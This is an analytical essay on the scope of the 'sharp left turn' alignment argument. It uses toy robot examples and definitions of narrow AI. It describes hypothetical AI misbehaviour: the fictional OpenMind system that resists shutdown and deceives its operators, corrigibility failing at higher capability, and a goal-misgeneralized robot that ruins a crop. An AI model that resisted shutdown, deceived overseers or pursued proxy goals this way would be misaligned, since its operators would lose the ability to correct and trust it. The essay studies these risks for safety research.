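# Does the sharp left turn argument apply only to general reasoners, or also to narrow superhuman AI?

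## The sharp left turn argument and what its authors say about its scope

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in AI development in which an AI's abilities begin to work far beyond the situations it met in training, while the properties that kept it obedient and safe fail to carry over. Nate Soares set out the argument under this name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay develops a point from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons for pessimism by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

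Both authors were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can work out how to act well in domains it was never prepared for. Neither text is about narrow superhuman AI, such as a chess program, which surpasses every human at one task and can do nothing else. Whether the argument also applies to narrow systems matters in practice, because one proposal for avoiding the danger is to build only those.

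### Four terms

An AI's capability is how well it can do something, such as translate a German contract into English without errors. Alignment is a separate property. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, which includes accepting correction and shutdown. Suppose an office program is halfway through deleting old files when its operator tells it to stop. Whether it is aligned in that respect depends on whether it stops, not on how well it deletes files. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misalignment means a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society, such as resisting shutdown.

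A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. For a driving system that has practised only on dry roads, the first day of snow is a distribution shift. A system generalizes if it keeps working after the shift. The sharp left turn is a prediction that a system's skill will generalize but its alignment will not.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to seek something because it helps with almost any goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even without any fear of death, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. The same reason would apply equally if it had to fetch tea.

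### The argument in five premises

Soares wrote the argument as continuous prose. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. Training pushes many different systems toward the same effective ways of thinking.
2. Those ways of thinking work far outside the training situations.
3. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goal toward the goal its developers intended.
4. Greater competence creates instrumental incentives that defeat the restraints developers trained in.
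5. The system can then do irreversible harm.

Soares illustrates premises 1 and 2 with an attractor well, a basin in a landscape where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls to the same low point. He argues that systems trained on very different tasks learn the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, because a simple logical structure underlies all the tasks. He compares this to arithmetic, where what someone learns about addition by pooling bags of apples also holds for coins and rocket fuel.

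Premise 3 is that the well has what Soares calls a free parameter, which is whatever the system is optimizing for. Two systems could be equally good at reasoning while one works to cure a disease and the other pursues something its developers never intended. Nothing about good reasoning favours the first goal, and no similar well pulls systems toward the goals their developers intended.

Premise 4 makes matters worse because a restraint such as "let the operators switch you off" is an obstacle to nearly anything a competent planner could be working toward. Soares expects such restraints to disappear, just as a child's arithmetic mistakes do once the child understands arithmetic. On premise 5, Soares predicts that some team will eventually have a system with enough mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly, probably without specific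 training for its most skilled feats. Yudkowsky adds that engineers could not learn from this failure, as they normally do, because nobody would survive it.

A fictional company called OpenMind illustrates the sequence. OpenMind trains its AI in many video games and simulated environments. The AI pursues objectives its operators describe in plain English. It allows characters marked as operators to remove it from a game, which the team takes as a sign that it will accept shutdown. It refrains from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, a building game, and it answers questions about moral dilemmas as well as it answers any others. The team concludes from this behavior that alignment was easy.

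After the system makes the turn, it still avoids a kind of wishful thinking that OpenMind had trained out of it, in which it convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving its operators where deception is useful. The same company taught both lessons using similar methods, so the different outcomes must come from the content of the lessons. Accurate beliefs about bad situations help with any goal, whereas accepting shutdown hinders almost any goal. Soares gives little weight to the system's good answers on moral dilemmas, since a system can learn which answers people consider correct without acting on them. Because Soares chose the story's ending, the story explains the prediction but isn't evidence for it.

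The essay is less clear about how the goal goes wrong, and readers have interpreted it in two ways. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the essay on the forum LessWrong, locates the change in training itself. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some purpose. Training rewards performance, and a more coherent agent performs better, so training moves the network toward one. But training can produce any coherent agent that scores well, including one whose goal differs from the purpose the rules served. On the other reading, the system's goal is slightly wrong from the beginning and never changes, but greater competence takes the system into situations where the error shows. This reading requires much less than the first, since it needs only the initial error and some new situations.

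Two commenters on Soares's essay raised objections. One granted that there is a logical structure to accurate thinking and another to the coherent pursuit of goals, but asked why a system should not learn the first long before the second. Such a system could have superhuman scientific ability with no tendency to resist shutdown, so premise 4 would not follow from premise 1. As an analogy, the commenter noted that learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not let anyone manufacture enormous amounts of matter, even though matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing. The other commenter argued that if abilities grow in small steps, developers can retrain the system at every step to keep it aligned, but conceded that this stops working once people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones.

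Some researchers reverse the central claim and hold that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. According to Steven Byrnes's summary in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), they argue that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful can apply it in many different situations. Byrnes doubts that the motivation would be robust enough. Byrnes also identifies the turn with the start of open-ended learning, and on Byrnes's account this has not happened yet, so observing present models cannot settle the dispute.

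### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's central analogy is the origin of human beings. Natural selection has a simple measure of success, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations, including copies that relatives carry. Selection shaped apes by this measure for millions of years without producing an ape that thinks about genetic fitness. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and in their surroundings those drives led to much the same behaviour as a concern for fitness would have.

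Then human intelligence generalized. People reached the Moon, although selection had never favoured their ancestors for being better rocket engineers. They also came to understand genetic fitness and could have eaten and had children purely for its sake, but they invented contraception and went on enjoying good food. MIRI's *The Problem*, an undated summary of the institute's position, adds the example of junk food. A taste for sweet and fatty things was a reliable guide to nourishment until people could manufacture the taste without the nourishment. In the argument, selection corresponds to training and the drives correspond to proxy goals, which match the intended goal during training and diverge from it elsewhere.

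Yudkowsky notes that human behaviour diverged from fitness long after farming began, during a quick burst of technology that upset many of the old conditions at once. If AI follows the same course, we would expect a long period before the turn in which a system grows more capable and still behaves well, so seeing such a period offers little reassurance.

Critics have disputed both halves of the comparison. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes the sudden human rise to a peculiarity of evolution. Our ancestors had almost no way to accumulate knowledge across generations, and evolution was so inefficient that anything able to get around this bottleneck, as culture did, would advance much faster. Pope thinks this explains the whole jump and leaves no reason to expect sharp gains in other learning systems. The objection is serious, but it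 concerns how abrupt the transition would be and does not undermine premise 3.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes premise 3 on the grounds that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure. If intelligence commonly broke the link with fitness, the historical record should contain species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped reproducing, and no one has found any. This is a fair point about the outcome so far, but a weaker one about the mechanism, because Soares's claim concerns what people aim at, and most people do not aim at fitness even when they achieve it. A third objection, from the replies to Soares, is that evolution built the brain's reward circuits, and each person then learns values during life under the influence of those circuits. If so, the mismatch to measure is between people's values and their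 reward circuits, which may be a good deal smaller than the mismatch between their values and their genes.

The comparison with human evolution rests on a single case, a general reasoner, so it cannot show whether generality caused human aims to diverge from genetic fitness or only widened the gap. Other animals suggest that such a gap can open without general reasoning. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling toward the brightest part of the horizon, and on a built-up beach they crawl competently toward the street lamps instead.

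### Why training corrects beliefs and leaves goals alone

Three consecutive items in *AGI Ruin* give reasons that do not rest on evolution. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error to carry parcels to the bin named on the label, and in training the right bin always happens to be red. If the robot's map shows a shelf in the wrong place, the robot crashes, its score falls, and training fixes the map. But if the robot has learned to head for red bins and ignore the label, it still scores perfectly, so training doesn't correct this. When a label later names a blue bin, the robot avoids every obstacle but takes the parcel to a red one.

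The developers can add blue bins to the training once they think of it, but they did not have to think of the misplaced shelf, because the crash exposed it. Yudkowsky argues more generally that questions about the environment have close to a single answer, and that a simple training process will push a system toward it. He argues that the choice of a goal is unlimited, since many possible goals are each internally consistent, and that training does not push against a goal that fits the tested cases but diverges on a wider range.

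In item 22, Yudkowsky gives a reason for premises 1 and 2. He argues that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why general intelligence exists rather than only unrelated special-purpose solutions. He thinks alignment has no such core, or at least none that training would easily find.

Item 23 concerns corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky calls it "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions by their expected results. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without also trying to get itself switched off. In the next item, Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special exception, that 222 plus 222 is 555. The system might learn the exception for problems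 like those in training, but on unfamiliar problems it would very probably revert to correct arithmetic. Yudkowsky also warns in item 23 that much of the reasoning that leads a system to resist correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence, in which case good behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

These items assume different things about the system. The warehouse robot in the example is extremely narrow, and item 21 applies to it unchanged. Item 23 applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown as an event with consequences, which the robot may not be able to do.

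### How general the system has to be

Soares comes closest to stating the scope in a footnote. Some readers had assumed the turn meant recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. Soares replies that this is one possible route, and that the essay is about "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. The main text describes systems that begin to work very well in domains far from their training, specifically ones that allow them to reshape the world. This description sets two conditions, breadth and power, and a chess program meets neither.

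Common usage has followed Soares. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the scenario as one in which capabilities generalize "across many domains" while alignment fails to generalize to the new ones. Victoria Krakovna and three fellow alignment researchers broke the argument into three claims, the first of which includes generality. The claims are roughly that capabilities will generalize far, to many domains; that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition; and that people will be unable to step in, because they either do not notice in time or cannot solve the problem fast enough.

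Krakovna and colleagues include many domains in the argument because no one is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so an AI that is good at that task must have acquired the ability from training on something else. This reasoning makes breadth a condition for catastrophe, but it does not imply that a system needs breadth to have the wrong goal. In their account, the risk would be higher if abilities in different domains improved at the same time or in a sudden jump, but the threat does not depend on either.

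Yudkowsky's wording is less settled. Item 21 concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far", while item 22 repeats the conclusion with the condition "once they start to generalize at all". A Go program that plays well in positions no one has ever seen is generalizing in some sense, so the second phrase, taken literally, covers many narrow systems. But the core structure described in the rest of item 22 is meant to explain general intelligence in contrast with special-purpose solutions, so Yudkowsky most likely had general systems in mind throughout and was not choosing between two thresholds. Even so, the reason given in item 21, that training does not correct errors in the goal that it never tests, is not limited to general systems.

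When MIRI discusses narrow systems, it uses each one to illustrate a single part of the danger. *AGI Ruin* cites the game-playing program AlphaZero to show that an AI can surpass all human knowledge of a subject within about a day. *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate goal-directed behaviour. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and it changes its plans to get around any obstacle. It takes pieces and restricts the opponent's options because doing so helps it win, which is a simple example of an instrumental incentive. MIRI says outright that Stockfish is not a superintelligence, and locates the danger in an AI that acts in the physical world as ruthlessly as Stockfish plays chess.

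In an exchange beneath Soares's essay, a defender of the argument makes the same division by difficulty. Soares had used as a test case the problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. A critic proposed a more natural test, a robot that enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The defender answered that the coffee robot could be far less intelligent and would be far easier to align, so it would not capture the hard part of the problem. The two tasks are equally limited, but the defender distinguishes them by how much ability each demands.

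A purely narrow system therefore falls outside the argument as its authors framed it, though MIRI has more recently added, in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), that a system pushed far enough in one field would not stay narrow. The authors' reasons are another matter, since some of them apply to narrow systems and some do not. Asking whether "the argument" covers narrow AI runs together three questions that can have different answers:

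1. Does the mismatch between capabilities and goals occur in narrow systems? A system would show it by staying competent in new situations of its own domain while pursuing something its developers did not intend. Premise 3 is the main one at stake, along with a modest version of premise 2.
2. Does the abrupt transition occur? Speed alone is not enough. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days, and no trained restraint gave way, because it had none that greater skill at Go would give it reason to evade. A sharp left turn in a narrow system would need the rise in skill to carry the system well beyond its training and to bring premise 4 into play.
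3. Does catastrophe follow? This is premise 5, and it depends on what the system can affect as well as on what it is aiming at. The warehouse robot has a wrong goal and pursues it well, and the damage is a parcel in the wrong bin.

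## What it means for an AI system to be narrow

People use "narrow" for several different properties, and whether a narrow system can pursue the wrong goal, make an abrupt transition or cause a catastrophe depends on which of them it has. For example, a chess engine such as Stockfish takes in a board position and outputs a move. A general language model, which has learned from an enormous body of text, can also be told to play chess and reply only with moves. The two might look much the same to an opponent, but the engine can represent only chess positions, whereas the language model has also learned about programmers, software companies and computers that people switch off. If the user mentioned a plan to shut the system down after the game, only the language model could take this into account.

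### Five ways to be narrow

A system can be narrow in its training data, its objective, its actions, what it can represent about the world, or the range of problems it can solve. Many systems are narrow in one of these respects and broad in another, so each property needs its own test.

A system's training data are narrow if they all belong to one domain, as with an engine that has learned only from chess games. Checking this requires the full training record, including that of any earlier model the developers started from. Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a special subject. If they describe only the fine-tuning, a system trained on very broad data can look narrow.

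The objective is the score that training raises. One can test whether it is narrow by working out what a system would have to be good at to score perfectly. Winning at chess is a narrow objective because it only requires being good at chess. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet is a broad objective, even though it is a single objective with a short formula, because a perfect predictor would have to continue a chess commentary, a chemistry lecture and a quarrel between neighbours. A narrow objective doesn't guarantee that the system ends up with the goal its developers had in mind, as the warehouse robot shows.

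A system's actions are narrow if its outputs can change only a few things. The test is to list every possible output and trace what it can affect. A chess engine, for example, can only choose legal moves, none of which edits a file. Whether a system is narrow in this sense depends as much on how people deploy it as on the system itself, since they can connect the same language model to a form that accepts only chess moves or to a command line.

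A list of a system's outputs may not show how much they affect the world. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore distinguishes three kinds of environment. People can usually reset a simulated environment, such as a board game. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, such as a road, the system acts directly and some of the results are permanent. A program that recommends trades to a financial adviser and a program that executes them could produce identical lists of trades, but the adviser can refuse the recommendations.

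A system is narrow in what it can represent if its internal states distinguish only between situations within one domain. A chess engine's internal state changes when a pawn moves but not when its operator is replaced, because its input carries no information about the operator. Researchers can test other systems the same way, by changing one outside fact, keeping everything else constant, and checking whether the internal state changes. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, but if the probe fails, the fact may still be there in a form the probe can't read. A restricted input is better evidence of narrowness, though still imperfect, because a network can infer facts it was never given. For instance, a network trained on human chess games might learn to track how strong each player is.

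The remaining property is the range of problems that a system's methods can solve. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow systems as those that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change of context or task. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that knights moved three squares and then one, instead of two and then one. Human players could start a game immediately, though they would play badly. A chess engine would need new code for the rules and probably new training.

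This test applies to the finished system, not the method that produced it. AlphaZero's training method, in which a program learns by playing against itself, works for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained network plays only one of them.

### What the existing definitions measure

Most published definitions of narrow and general AI deal with the range of problems a system can solve. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of this range. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A program's skill may not reflect such an ability, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge of it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires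 new skills.

Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game is at the lowest level. It doesn't generalize, because no position is new to it. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as labeling a new photograph as a cat or a dog after learning from many others. Broad generalization means handling unforeseen situations across a whole category of related tasks. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, had achieved it.

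One of Chollet's examples of broad generalization is a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered, a test that a critic also proposed to Soares. Making coffee is a limited job, but Chollet doubted that even the most advanced systems of the time could generalize broadly enough for tasks like this. A system can therefore need considerable breadth to perform a single task in a wide range of situations.

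Chollet also requires the test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, a condition that many benchmarks fail to meet. If an engineer foresees a situation and writes a rule for it, the system's success reflects the engineer's foresight. Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this if developers know the tasks in advance. Of the definitions considered here, Chollet's comes closest to testing premise 2 of the sharp left turn argument, that a system's ways of thinking will work far outside its training.

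Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, contrasts two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, an agent does well at a task because its developers optimized it for that task. In the generalization-based approach, an agent can do new tasks with little or no task-specific training by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. The early language model GPT-2 illustrates the generalization-based approach. Its developers trained it only to predict the next word, and it then achieved record results on several other language tasks.

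The amount of available data partly determines how far each approach can go. Ngo expects the task-based approach to go a long way in driving, where developers can collect plenty of data, but not in running a company. There are few chief executives to learn from, and each decision depends on the state of the firm, its rivals and the wider world. Still, Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because tasks can be divided in more than one way. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played opponents with different styles, which could count as one task or two.

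In a written debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that systems had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding while being much less general than people had expected these achievements to require. Ngo's contrast helps explain this, but it concerns where a system's competence comes from and doesn't settle what the system can affect.

The best-known classification is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which sorts systems by generality and performance. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance ranges from no AI at all to superhuman, which means better than every person. The paper lists Stockfish, AlphaZero and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as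 superhuman narrow AI.

Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do and deliberately ignore how they do it. The leading language models of 2023 therefore count both as general systems at the lowest level of AI performance and as competent narrow systems for some tasks, such as writing short essays. This is a reasonable way to grade ability, but treating a narrow classification as evidence about safety is misleading, because a model graded only on its essays still has its knowledge of the world.

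Morris and colleagues expect the risks from every category of narrow AI to come more from what people do with the systems, such as misusing them, than from the systems themselves. This is plausible for Stockfish, but the classification doesn't support it for a language model that counts as narrow only because of the task being examined.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns and propose a scale from 0, for no ability in any domain, to 5, for the full range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo is at level 1 because it plays only one game, Go. A Waymo self-driving car is at level 2 because driving involves several related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 is at level 3.

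Regulators need a test they can apply easily. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are non-binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the EU's AI law. They presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls the amount of computation an imperfect proxy and gives examples of models that exceed the threshold but aren't general-purpose. One is a chess model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. Another is a speech transcriber trained with the same amount of computation, which meets the criterion because it produces text, but isn't general-purpose if transcribing is all it can do competently.

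*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes a more thorough procedure. It first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, which would rule out a chess engine. It then measures four areas of ability, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, against human performance and combines the scores.

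Whether a model counts as general-purpose can depend on how its scores in different areas are combined. Suppose a model scores 90 in three areas and 10 in a fourth, and the threshold is 50. The ordinary average is 70, so the model passes easily. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to weak areas, is about 52, so it barely passes. The harmonic mean, which gives them even more weight, is 30, so it fails. Burden and colleagues discuss all three methods and leave the choice to policymakers.

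### How generality differs from skill, autonomy and speed

A system can be broad but bad at nearly everything. In Morris and colleagues' table, the language models of 2023 are general but only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks, while Stockfish is narrow and beats every human at chess. Still, some kinds of skill may require breadth to reach a superhuman level. Whether they do is a question about how intelligence works, and it shouldn't be settled by using "narrow" to mean "weak".

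Autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, doesn't consistently increase with generality either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car at level 4 of 5 for autonomy because it drives without a person at the controls, but they rate ChatGPT-3.5, a more general system, at only level 2. They give AlphaGo the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much broader language model that can operate a computer. Autonomy also depends partly on designers' choices. Morris and colleagues note that a team could build a very capable system and use it only as a consultant that answers when asked.

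Speed is the easiest of these to separate from generality. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and can do almost nothing else. Speed still matters for safety because a fast system leaves people less time to step in, but this applies to an automated trading program as much as to a general reasoner.

### Six systems compared

Applying the five tests to six kinds of system gives the results below. The theorem prover here is built from a language model and trained to write proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step.

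| System | Training data | Objective | Actions | What it can represent | Range of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: chess positions | Narrow: winning games | Narrow: legal moves | Narrow: chess positions | Narrow: chess |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: known sequences and structures | Narrow: accurate structures | Narrow: predictions that people use | Narrow: molecules | Narrow: molecular structure |
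| AI weather model | Narrow: past weather | Narrow: accurate forecasts | Narrow: forecasts that people use | Narrow: the atmosphere | Narrow: weather |
| Formal theorem prover | Broad text, then proofs | Broad, then narrow: proofs that pass the check | Narrow: lines of proof | Probably broad | Intermediate: formal mathematics |
| Language model fine-tuned on one subject | Broad text, then one subject | Broad, then narrow | Fairly broad: any text | Broad | Broad, perhaps weaker outside the subject |
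| General model told to play chess | Broad | Broad: only the request is narrow | Depends on the connection | Broad | Broad |

The chess engine, the protein predictor and the weather model are narrow by every test, but their effects differ in reach. A wrong hurricane forecast can leave people in the storm's path, whereas a wrong chess move loses a game. The weather model's output affects the public through forecasters and officials, and how much protection this mediation gives depends on whether they can recognize a bad forecast.

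The theorem prover is narrow in its actions but may not be narrow in what it represents. Its outputs are lines of proof, and a checker rejects any line that doesn't follow, so its actions are about as restricted as those of a chess engine. But it may retain much of what the original language model learned about people and computers. A prover trained only on formal proofs would be narrow in what it represents as well. Both provers might find the same proofs, in which case their results wouldn't reveal the difference.

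Calling a language model "narrow" because it was fine-tuned on contract law is misleading. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to produce and makes it better at contracts, but doesn't by itself erase its knowledge of other subjects. Removing that knowledge takes methods designed for the purpose. If a company sells the model as a "narrow legal AI", the label describes the product's intended use, and the model might still answer a chemistry question well.

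The Commission's speech transcriber has nearly the opposite properties. It does one job, but people talk about a great many subjects, so its training data are broad. To choose between "the patient's heart" and "the patient's hart", it must have learned something about which words belong together. Researchers would need probes to find out how much it represents beyond such patterns, because the number of tasks it can perform doesn't show this.

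Self-driving cars raise a different problem, because a single domain can include people. To drive safely, a car has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do, and it acts directly in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car lower than ChatGPT-3.5 for generality but two levels higher for efficacy, their term for how much a system can affect its environment and how much that environment matters. The car is narrow in the jobs it can do, but its environment is more complex than a chessboard.

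Only the instruction given to the general model that plays chess is certainly narrow. The model has a narrow task, but it isn't a narrow system. Restricting its output to legal moves would narrow its actions while the restriction held, but the model would still represent the same things about the world.

### Which properties matter for the argument

For assessing the sharp left turn argument, a useful definition of a narrow system is one that is confined to a single domain in what it can represent, what actions it can take and what problems it can solve. Narrow training data and a narrow objective make this more likely but don't guarantee it, so a system trained this way counts as narrow only if it also meets all three conditions.

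The range of problems matters most for premises 1 and 2, because they concern the ways of thinking that training produces and how widely those work. The variety of the training data and the breadth of the objective also matter, because they affect whether training favours general methods or tricks that work in only one place.

Premise 3 depends on whether the training data and objective distinguish the intended goal from others that would score equally well. Neither narrowness nor more data of the same kind ensures that they do. A million more parcels from the same warehouse would not have corrected the robot's preference for red bins.

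Premise 4 depends first on what a system can represent, but also on whether it can take any action that would make a difference. A language model that represents its operators but can output only legal chess moves could do very little to stop them, whereas one with access to the computer it runs on may be able to do a lot.

Premise 5 depends on the reach of the system's actions, including their indirect effects through people. The range of problems the system can solve also matters, because an action does great harm only if the system can work out how to use it. Yudkowsky made a related distinction in the debate with Ngo. He had no great objection to an AI that proves very hard theorems, but considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem because, unlike theorem proving, it offers a route to decisive power over the world.

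## Which steps of the argument need general reasoning

Only some steps of the argument depend on how general the system is. Premise 3, that nothing pulls a system's goal toward the intended one, can hold for a system that knows only one domain, which may even be more exposed to the problem than a language model. Premises 1 and 2 hold in a weaker form within one domain. Premise 4 requires a system that can get around a restraint, and premise 5 requires one that can affect things people cannot repair. A general reasoner probably meets both conditions, but a system can meet either without being a general reasoner.

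### Skill that carries over within one domain

AlphaZero is a useful test of premise 1, that training pushes different systems toward the same ways of thinking, because its networks for chess, shogi and Go all came from one training method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave each network only the rules of its game and started it from random play. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by being more selective about which ones to examine.

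AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings that people play most often, without having seen a human game. People and AlphaZero learned chess in very different ways but arrived at the same first moves, presumably because those moves work well under the rules. This is the kind of convergence that premise 1 describes, but it was limited to chess, since each AlphaZero network can play only one game.

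The three networks show no sign of the lessons Soares has in mind, which a system learns for itself and can use anywhere. All three programs look ahead, estimate how good a position is and concentrate on promising moves, but DeepMind's engineers wrote that procedure into them. The networks did not learn it in training and could not apply it to a fourth game. For a narrow system, premise 1 means only that its domain has right answers and that training tends to find them.

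Premise 2 is that the system's ways of thinking work far outside its training. Narrow systems also meet a weaker version of this premise, since they can handle new situations within their domain, but a system that worked well in distant domains would by definition not be narrow. However, some domains, such as molecular biology, are so large that a system could go far beyond its training without leaving them. Whether it would be dangerous there depends on what it can affect, which premise 5 covers.

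### Why a wrong goal can cost nothing in training

The warehouse robot kept its wrong goal through training because the goal never lowered its score. A similar example with numbers shows how much harm such a goal can do later. A robot picks tomatoes in a greenhouse. It stands at a crossing and can move into the north, east, south or west aisle. In every training level, one aisle holds 100 ripe tomatoes and the others hold only unripe ones. Each aisle has the ripe fruit in a quarter of the levels. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the number of ripe tomatoes the robot misses.

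The robot could have either of two goals. The intended one is to collect ripe fruit, and the other is to collect red things. In the training greenhouse all the ripe tomatoes are red and nothing else is, so both goals recommend the same aisle in every level. The robot can see where the fruit is, but it chooses its turn by a map, and the map may have north and south swapped. With the swapped map it goes the wrong way in half of the levels and misses 100 tomatoes each time. The average loss is therefore:

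| | Goal: ripe fruit | Goal: red things |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 0 | 0 |
| North and south swapped | 50 | 50 |

Training corrects the map because the error loses the robot 50 tomatoes a level, whichever goal it has, but it doesn't correct the wrong goal, since having that goal loses no tomatoes. The robot's goal therefore depends on other things, such as which goal is easier for the network to represent. That may well be redness here, because a camera registers it directly.

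After training, the owner plants varieties that ripen yellow or green and leaves red buckets and labels in the aisles. Suppose that the numbers of ripe tomatoes and red things in an aisle are now independent, and that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Given a choice of *n* aisles, a robot with the intended goal goes to the one with the most ripe tomatoes, which holds about 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) of them on average. A robot whose goal is red things goes to the reddest aisle, which holds 50 ripe tomatoes on average, because colour no longer indicates ripeness.

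| Aisles to choose from | Ripe fruit, intended goal | Ripe fruit, wrong goal | Cost of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 99 | 99 | 50 | 49 |

Both robots have perfect maps, and each makes the best choice by its own standard. The loss grows because more options help only a robot that is looking for the right thing, but it never exceeds 50 because no aisle holds more than 100 tomatoes.

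A sprayer full of red paint adds a different kind of option. Using it produces 5,000 red things and ruins 5,000 ripe tomatoes. The robot with the intended goal leaves it alone and picks 99 tomatoes. The other robot sprays the crop, and the loss from its wrong goal rises from 49 tomatoes to 5,099. It didn't need general reasoning to do this, because somebody had put the sprayer within reach and the robot could tell what spraying would do. A general reasoner could have thought of using paint by itself. Training never compared the two goals on options that the developers didn't think of, and a general reasoner can find many more of those.

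Premise 3 therefore holds for some narrow systems, and trained agents in the video game CoinRun have made this kind of mistake. Still, the example shows only that both goals fit the loss equally well, not that the robot will learn the wrong one. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more*, a 2022 collection of arguments by Ramana Kumar, makes a related objection. The commenter argues that feedback is meant to change how the system thinks, rather than to be a target for it to maximize, and that if the resulting system has the right goals, it doesn't matter that the same feedback would also have fitted others. This is a fair objection to treating a wrong goal as certain, but the tomato robot's developers would still need evidence other than its perfect score to tell which goal it had.

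### Learning that creates its own new situations

In the greenhouse example, the owner caused the distribution shift by planting new varieties. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes describes how a system could cause one itself through open-ended learning, in which it generates new ideas, selects the ones that work, and accumulates them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data.

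New knowledge creates new options, such as contraception and junk food. By inventing these, people left the conditions that had shaped their drives. Their skills still worked, because generating and selecting ideas works in any orderly world, where people can see whether their plans succeed or fail. In the pessimistic argument as Byrnes presents it, there is no similar feedback on whether the result was good.

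A learner does not have to be very intelligent to change its own situation. One of Byrnes's examples is an animal species that digs holes and, over a very long time, changes the soil it lives in. Byrnes thinks that people have done this faster and more wildly than any other species. A narrow learner then differs from a general one in how many new kinds of option its learning opens up.

AlphaZero has all three ingredients. It generates games by playing against itself, the rules select by scoring each finished game, and the network accumulates what the games have taught it. For each position, the network outputs a set of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, which is its estimate of the final result. A search then plays out possible continuations, guided by these outputs, and returns improved move probabilities **π**. When the game ends, the rules give a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss,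 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the game's result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third penalizes large parameters. The improved network plays the next games and reaches positions that weaker versions never reached, so AlphaZero creates its own distribution shift.

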